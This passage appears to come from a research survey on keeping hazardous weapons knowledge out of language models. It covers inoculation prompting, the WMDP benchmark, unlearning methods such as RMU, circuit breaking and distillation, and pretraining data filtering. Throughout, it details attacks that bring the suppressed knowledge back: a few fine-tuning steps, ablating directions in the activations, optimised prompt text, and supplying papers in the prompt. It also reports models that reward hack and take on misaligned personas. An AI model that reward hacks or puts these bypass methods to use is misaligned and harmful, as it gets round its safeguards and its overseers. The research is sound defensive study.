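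The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how likely the model being trained was to write them. After training on the most likely answers, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time under the inoculation prompt, and Qwen 2.7%. After training on much less likely answers, the rates were 8.7% and 15.8%. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that a model has little left to learn when the instruction already makes it produce something close to the training answer.

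MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment with their own test prompts, which did not include the inoculation prompt. Their result therefore does not show how much misalignment would return if the inoculation prompt were added back, a question Dubiński and colleagues leave to future work. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because models associate reward hacking less strongly with evil.

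*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. It also reports that some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present in testing.

### Testing a persona overlay before release

None of these experiments tested whether a cue can make a model reveal hazardous knowledge. But a persona overlay relies on the same Assistant character, so it could fail under the same kinds of cue. A model might refuse to give a hazardous recipe in ordinary conversation but provide it when the prompt resembles the data it learned bad behaviour from.

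A developer therefore can't rely on a clean result from generic questions. It can write matched tests like the maritime questions, adding topics, formats and system prompts from each batch of its training data. If it used inoculation prompts, it should test them word for word, in paraphrase and in reverse. Outside auditors would have to guess the cues unless the developer let them see the training data. Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure could help to rank candidate prompts, but somebody still has to think of them. The results from MacDiarmid and colleagues are a reason to include tasks where the model acts as an agent.

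Tests also need enough samples. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a test with 100 answers will miss the problem about two times in three, and it takes about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Results also vary between training runs that use the same data. When told to be funny, inoculated models said they were Hitler from 0% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The developer should therefore test the exact model it intends to release.

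A model's account of its values is again a poor guide to its behaviour. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents.

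## Unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU, and tests of what remains

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, so that the knowledge is unavailable whichever persona the model adopts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of weapons-related knowledge and RMU, a method for unlearning it. Most later work on unlearning hazardous knowledge uses one or both.

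### The WMDP benchmark

AI companies and governments had mostly tested models for dangerous knowledge in private, so outside researchers had no common way to tell whether an unlearning method worked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of 3,668 questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

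A public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the hazardous material, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics or single components. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. They assumed that a model that loses this nearby knowledge will also lose much of the dangerous knowledge. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but this inference is much less reliable when somebody has trained the model to score badly.

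### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) needs a forget set and a retain set. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from research papers and the computer security forget set from documents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. They did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted the model to unlearn a whole field from samples of it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

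The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains another copy to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

*x*<sub>f</sub> is a passage from the forget set and *x*<sub>r</sub> is one from the retain set. *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>r</sub> are their lengths in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads, and *t* is a single token. *M*<sub>updated</sub>(*t*) is the activation for that token at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *M*<sub>frozen</sub>(*t*) is the activation at the same layer of the original model. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction of length 1, and *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should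 be. The double bars with a superscript 2 denote squared distance, 𝔼 denotes an average over passages, and α sets how much the retain set counts.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10. The target for hazardous text is then (6, 8). If a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 25 + 36 = 61, and training pulls it strongly towards (6, 8). If a token in a Wikipedia article originally had the activation (2, 1) and has drifted to (2, 2), its squared distance from the original is 1, and training nudges it back towards (2, 1).

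The forget term reaches zero only when every token of hazardous text produces the same activation. The later layers then receive an oversized activation that carries no information about the passage, and the model tends to write gibberish. On ordinary text, the activations stay close to the original model's, and the model works as before. Li and colleagues found they needed to change the weights of only three adjacent layers.

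RMU lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter open-weight model, from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its computer security score from 49.7% to 29.0%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. On a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, three earlier unlearning methods removed less biology knowledge than RMU and did more damage to general knowledge. But RMU was not very precise, as it also sharply lowered Zephyr's scores in virology and computer security on the general test, though much of that material is harmless. RMU has since become a common comparison for other methods, including data filtering and separable modules.

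Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models still held hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This test used only one question from each field. Li and colleagues noted that RMU, which changes so few layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

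### Circuit breaking and the choice of target

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closely related to RMU. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes it as making directions for unwanted concepts orthogonal. RMU pushes activations toward one arbitrary point, whereas circuit breaking turns them away from the direction that would have led to harmful output. Either way, the network ends up in a state from which it can't continue the harmful text sensibly. Both objectives can be met without changing the weights that store the knowledge, as long as the activations no longer reach them in a usable form. That may be why circuit breaking made little difference to the worst attacks in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

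RMU does not need a random direction. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with directions that stand for particular concepts, and added these to the original activations on hazardous text. A random direction lowered Mistral-7B's WMDP score from 55.7% to 25.5%. A truthfulness direction lowered it to 25.0% and also raised the model's score on a separate truthfulness test by 6 to 15 points, depending on the measure. Other directions changed the model's sentiment, its language or how readily it refused.

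Dang and colleagues suggest that a strong signal of either kind overwhelms the network and obscures the knowledge. A developer could therefore use the same mechanism to produce behavior very similar to refusal, so it is hard to treat a low score after such training as evidence that the model has lost specific facts.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning holds up any differently under attack than ordinary safety training. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. They trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and the third to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on questions about the same hazardous topics. To detect knowledge behind a refusal, they scored whichever of the four options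 a model assigned the highest probability.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after several attacks. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
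| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Training on ten examples of harmless biology restored almost all of the RMU model's score, slightly more than it restored in the model with refusal training. The examples did not contain the hazardous material, so the model could not have learned it from them. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

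Removing directions from the activations is even stronger evidence, because it doesn't change the weights or supply new text. It restored the RMU model's accuracy to the original level, so essentially all the biology knowledge that the test measures remained. For this result, Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which a real attacker may not have. They also devised a version that doesn't need the original, and the fine-tuning attacks don't need it either.

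A failed attack is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues' automated jailbreak failed after 2,500 steps, but when Łucki and colleagues adapted that kind of attack to RMU, a single piece of optimised text raised accuracy across the whole test by 24 points.

RMU did better than refusal training in one test. When the researchers tried to read answers from the activations between layers, accuracy stayed close to chance for the RMU model but was well above chance for the model trained to refuse. As with Dingeto's lie-detector test, however, low accuracy did not mean that the knowledge was gone from the weights.

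NPO resisted most of the attacks better than RMU, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's resistance may reflect broader damage to the model. Multiple-choice accuracy can overstate the danger of a recovered model. Some of the optimised texts got the RMU model to hold a conversation about the hazardous questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

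### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, design a test to show whether recovered knowledge was still in the weights or came from the retraining text. They randomly divide the unlearned facts into two groups, T and V. The attacker retrains the model on T and then tests it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help the model guess those in V.

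One of their examples is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose a model knows the founding years of 100 organisations, and its developer unlearns all of them, so that its score on four-option questions falls to 25%. An attacker then retrains it on 80 of the years and tests it on the other 20, including the WHO's. Knowing when 80 other organisations were founded does not tell anyone whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had removed the 20 years from the weights, the model would get about 5 right by guessing. The chance of guessing 18 or more is below one in 500 million, so a score of 18 could not plausibly be luck. The attacker never supplied the 20 years, so they must have been in the weights all along, and the retraining only undid whatever was keeping the model from using them.

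Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

*Y* is the correct answer to a question, θ is the original weights, and *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning. *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a perfectly unlearned model would not differ in any predictable way.

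They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts: the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out, and invented birthdays. Each time, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Besides RMU, they tried training the model on wrong answers and training it to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well, which they call gradient difference. They measured how much came back as a ratio:

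$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This ratio slightly overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65%, random guessing would still give a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 57%, which is roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

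Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts from the model. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model was useless, scoring only 25% on the material it was supposed to retain, but retraining still brought back much of its knowledge of dates.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for wrong answers, little better than guessing, but it was still high for RMU. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Experiments that plant a fact and then unlearn it may therefore make a method look more effective than it would be on hazardous knowledge, which a model mostly learns in pretraining.

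The birthdays also allowed two checks on the test. In the first, a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, so the facts were close to independent. In the second, the researchers taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays using the second half, which guaranteed that the facts remained in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

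A low recovery rate would still not prove that the facts had been removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because examples of any part of the skill teach the model something about the rest. To find out whether a skill is gone, developers still have to compare the amounts of training needed to recover it.

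Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, which other researchers had designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search for good training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Che and colleagues report in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that even defences built to resist tampering can be easy to undo. They recommend that developers test attacks on a model's internals as well as attacks through prompts before deploying it, and they released 64 models so that others could study why some suppression is weaker.

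### Why forgotten material comes back

In 2026, researchers proposed more detailed explanations of how so little training can undo unlearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined which parts of a model's activations unlearning changes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next most important direction, and so on. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few components accounted for most of the variation across the forget set, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

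Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning attacks easily changed them back. The researchers measured the reversal along each component as follows:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\; v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\; v_k\rangle} \;\approx\; 1 - e^{-b\,\sigma_k^2\, n}$$

Here *h*<sub>o</sub> is the original activation, *h*<sub>u</sub> the activation after unlearning, *h*<sub>r</sub> the activation after the attack, and *v*<sub>k</sub> the direction of component *k*. A value of 1 means the attack completely reversed the change, and 0 means it had no effect. For the dominant components, measured values were often above 0.9. The right-hand side is a theoretical approximation, in which σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance along the component, *n* the number of training steps and *b* a constant. If *bn* is 0.03, a component with a variance of 100 recovers by 95%,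 and one with a variance of 1 by only 3%.

Dominant components represent patterns that many texts share, so training on almost any similar text will push the model back along them. Minor components relate more to the details of particular passages. The theory is a rough guide because it treats training as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's data have the same dominant components as the forget set.

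*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested which harmless texts bring forgotten material back. Texts on the same topic as the forgotten material lost most of their advantage when all kinds of text got the same number of training steps. Earlier work had suggested that same-topic texts were the most effective, but it had given some kinds of text more steps than others. In one test with Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

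They then separated topic from sentence structure, using a dataset of 200 fictitious authors. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn 10 of the authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set contained other facts about the same authors. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded like the test questions. Across three unlearning methods, the similarly worded questions brought back more of the forgotten names. In one setting, they brought names back after a few training steps, while the other facts never did, even though those facts included the authors' names.

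The model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over fully to knowledge from pretraining. But it fits Xiao and colleagues' account, because Yoon and colleagues found that texts with similar structure also produced similar activations and changed the weights in similar directions. A company that screens its customers' training data for hazardous topics would therefore miss harmless examples structured like the forgotten material.

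A secret can return even faster in a very small network. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a network with about 810,000 parameters to recite one secret sentence, then edited it until the probability of that sentence was close to zero. When they trained the edited network on the sentence again, the sentence came back in one step. Before this retraining, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could still distinguish the memorised sentence from a similar control with an accuracy of 1.000.

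This is weaker evidence of storage than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining data contained the secret itself. Rupa and Andy do not report how many steps a network that had never seen the secret would need to learn it. Their probe also had an easy task, since it had only one memorised passage to identify. Training on background text did not bring the secret back within 50 steps, so the edit withstood some incidental training. They still conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed.

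### Unlearning aimed at minor components

If changes to the dominant components are easy to undo, a developer could try to make the changes elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues developed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from each activation before calculating the unlearning loss, so training can lower the loss without changing them much. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains some of the network's internal outputs to become perpendicular to their original values. They also tried an existing technique, CIR, which filters the dominant components out of the weight updates.

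The table gives accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions, before and after Deeb and Roger's retraining attack. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

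The best combination left the model scoring not far above guessing after the attack, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than half a point. With the same combination, the model scored only 26.4% on the biology questions after retraining. These results are much better than RMU's, and the gains also appeared in Gemma and Qwen models.

Most of the improvement came from CIR, which MCU supplements. MCU by itself hardly helped RMU on these questions. The idea behind MCU still has some direct support, because when Xiao and colleagues removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

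They tested retraining much more thoroughly than other attacks, and suggest trying jailbreaks and reduced numerical precision in future work. Their formula implies that enough training can undo changes to minor components, though they argue that the attacker's updates along those components would largely cancel out. MCU has made the material harder to recover, but it is too early to say by how much. Yoon and colleagues offer a simpler measure, paraphrasing the forget set into many different sentence structures before unlearning. They report that this makes it harder for harmless text to bring the material back and does less damage to the model's other abilities.

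### Distillation into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use the unlearned model only as a teacher for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. They train a student with random initial weights on the unlearned model's outputs. The student learns the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, which are much harder to restore by fine-tuning than in the teacher.

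The knowledge that RMU hides is still in the teacher's weights, but the student never receives those weights. The student is trained only on what the teacher writes, which doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge if RMU has suppressed it successfully. So a method that only suppresses the knowledge in the teacher can keep it out of the student.

A fresh student seems to be essential. Lee and colleagues also took a model that already had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate an ideal teacher that had never encountered it. A few steps of fine-tuning still restored what the model was supposed to have lost. Similarly, after one of Rupa and Andy's small networks learned to imitate a clean teacher, it almost never recited its secrets, but a probe could still identify memorised passages with an accuracy of 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 in the teacher. Imitation changes what a network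 writes but does not force it to overwrite knowledge that it no longer expresses.

Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore propose UNDO, a version that needs less compute. The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. The noise damages everything stored in the weights, and distillation then repairs the abilities worth keeping. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge but require more repair. They report that UNDO also makes unlearning on WMDP more robust. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so they could add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra work.

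### Removal or suppression

RMU is a form of suppression, although Li and colleagues intended it to remove knowledge. Removing a few directions from the activations restored the original biology score without any change to the weights. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers also mostly hid pretrained facts, and attackers could still recover a good deal of knowledge after NPO.

However, unlike a persona overlay, RMU responds to the subject of a text regardless of who is speaking, so a prompt that only gives the model another character should not switch it off. That makes it a useful second barrier in a closed model, although Deeb and Roger cite work in which people got past it with hand-written jailbreaks. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. RMU might also limit the harm if the Assistant turned hostile, but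 only if the unlearning survived the training that caused the change. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, training on ten harmless examples was enough to undo it, so a developer would have to test for the hazardous knowledge again after any further training.

RMU adds very little protection to an open-weight model. Unlearning with CIR and MCU may do better, and its results are closer to what the survey of unlearning for cyber defence calls attenuation, in which the knowledge is weaker but still present. Of the three, distillation into a fresh network best fits the term removal, because the new weights never contained the knowledge unless the teacher's outputs revealed it. But distillation requires training another model, so it is more like data filtering than editing a finished model.

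## Leaving biology out of the training data

Data filtering, like distillation into a fresh network, aims to produce a model that never learned the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) how well filtering holds up when someone later trains the model on the missing material. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute or at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models.

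The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same design and settings but different data, so they could attribute differences in what the models knew to the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, came from a richer mix with many scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions.

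### The filtering pipeline

The pretraining data contained more than 400 million documents, and running a large language model on all of them would have taken too much compute. The pipeline therefore starts with a list of terms. A Llama model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as close to hazardous biology, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A text search then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The rest went straight into the training data. In the recipe example, the list would contain the names of rare ingredients, and the search would flag any page that mentioned at least two of them.

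A document that mentions two rare terms may still be harmless, so the next stage is a small classifier, ModernBERT, which reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each passage is to contain the unwanted material. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because hazardous knowledge also appears outside journals. They set the threshold very low, so the classifier rejects a document if it gives any passage a probability above about 1%.

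O'Brien and colleagues built two main filters from these parts. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the word list. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removes 4.96% of the documents instead of 9.36%. To keep the amount of science about the same, they replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had approved.

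Filtering added little computation to training. The weak filter added 0.61% to the total, and running both stages on all the data would have added 0.83%.

### Measuring knowledge without the shortcuts

A model can often guess the right option in WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would give. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. Their own unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest.

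In another version of the test, the model never sees the options together. It reads the question followed by one possible answer at a time, and the researchers calculate how likely it finds each answer:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid q,\, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps short answers from winning just because they are short. If a six-token answer has a total of −12 and a four-token answer has a total of −10, their scores are −2 and −2.5, so the longer answer wins. This version used the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options.

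A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of exam questions. To check this, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples that contained none of the hazardous material. Both improved by about 2 percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

The table shows the main results before any attack.

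| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice without shortcuts | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Continuing everyday descriptions | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

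When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, either because they retained some knowledge or because they could exploit clues in the options. General abilities hardly changed. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent improvement in the average score comes from the last-word test.

These results may slightly overstate how well the filter works on hazardous biology in general. Its word list and classifier came largely from WMDP's own collection of papers, which includes papers used to write the test questions.

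### Anthropic's own experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. They measured the effect by how far each model scored above chance:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filter} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filter} - 25\%}$$

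The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter left half of the advantage over chance, though on a different set of multiple-choice questions.

Anthropic's model had little knowledge of this material to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would work on a much more capable model. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning could restore, leaving that to future work.

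Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to choose a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at recognising harmful documents in a test set written by language models, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. They used a much smaller classifier instead, then tried adding Sonnet as a second check on what the small one had flagged. The combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents. A developer therefore can't judge a filter only by how well it classifies examples, and may have to train a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works.

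Other companies also filter but publish few details. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biology from the training data of an open-weight model, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

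### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. This is a demanding test because the papers are closely related to WMDP's questions. The longest runs took 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, and the model saw about 80,000 different passages twice each.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. Before fine-tuning, these methods did about as well as filtering, with slightly better results on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse results when each answer was scored separately.

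The filtered models resisted attack much better than the circuit-broken model, which returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training. The filtered models also improved, but they were still noticeably below that level at the end of the longest runs. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement over earlier safeguards at more than tenfold, because those safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps.

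Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. RMU had failed in a similar way after training on ten examples of harmless biology. A filtered model contains much less hazardous knowledge, so a company that fine-tunes it for an ordinary purpose is less likely to bring that knowledge back by accident.

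The attack was still tiny compared with pretraining:

$$\frac{300 \text{ million}}{550 \text{ billion}} = \frac{3 \times 10^{8}}{5.5 \times 10^{11}} \approx 0.055\%$$

That is about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The gap in computing time is similar, since training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 hours of processor time. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single full fine-tuning attack took about 10 hours and would cost around $50. Filtering is therefore hard to reverse compared with unlearning, but reversing it takes far less data and computing time than training a new model.

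O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. However, the $200,000 also paid for test questions that an attacker would not need, and O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort spent on such data and its effect is poorly understood. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, the researchers say they aimed for resistance rather than complete robustness, and hope this is enough against people with little data.

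Where data is easy to get, the barrier to restoring a removed capability is mostly the price of computing. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. In their largest model, this clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or the models.

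### Later challenges and additions

O'Brien and colleagues tried no more than 300 million tokens, and a better attack might need fewer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a change to the attack that required few extra resources let the strongly filtered model learn its training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. They conclude that the filter may provide little or no resistance of its own. On new questions, the filtered model scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model. This suggests that it still lacked some knowledge, but with only three runs per condition, the gap could partly be chance.

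O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the removed hazardous papers with false information, then added these versions to the annealing data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the subject, and so better at guessing.

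*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by training the model against the removed documents. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it added one step that trained the model to assign lower probability to some of the removed documents. A model with about a billion parameters then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. When RMU was applied to the filtered model instead, it needed only 0.15 million.

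These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, because predicting medical text is a different goal from answering questions correctly. The extra suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did. But the result suggests that suppressing a subject works better during pretraining than afterwards.

### Information supplied in the prompt

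A filtered model can still use hazardous information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The models answered the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it.

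The test imitates a search tool that always finds the right page, so it probably overstates how well a real search would work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the page could read it without the model's help. The model may still help with material that the person has but can't understand. As models get better at finding and combining sources, filtering will probably remove less of the help they can give.

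Circuit breaking works much better than filtering when the relevant information is in the prompt, because it responds to the subject the network is processing, wherever the information came from. Circuit-broken models often failed to answer even when an abstract in the prompt contained the answer. The two methods complement each other because filtering limits what the model learns in training, while circuit breaking limits what it can do with text in the prompt.

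Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models also made them more resistant to two other attacks, and they did about as well as before on the other tests. The first attack put 16 example questions with answers in the prompt, and filtering alone was weaker against it than circuit breaking. The second manipulated the models' activations to draw out correct answers. Against this attack, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when each answer was scored separately.

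Combining filtering with circuit breaking suits a closed model best, because its users can't retrain it. Someone with the weights can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then put the missing information in the prompt. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt containing the relevant abstract. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and argues that aggressive filtering will not hold up as models become more capable.

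### Harms that filtering does not reach

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, one by Maini and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. The earlier researchers suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

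O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful answers. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

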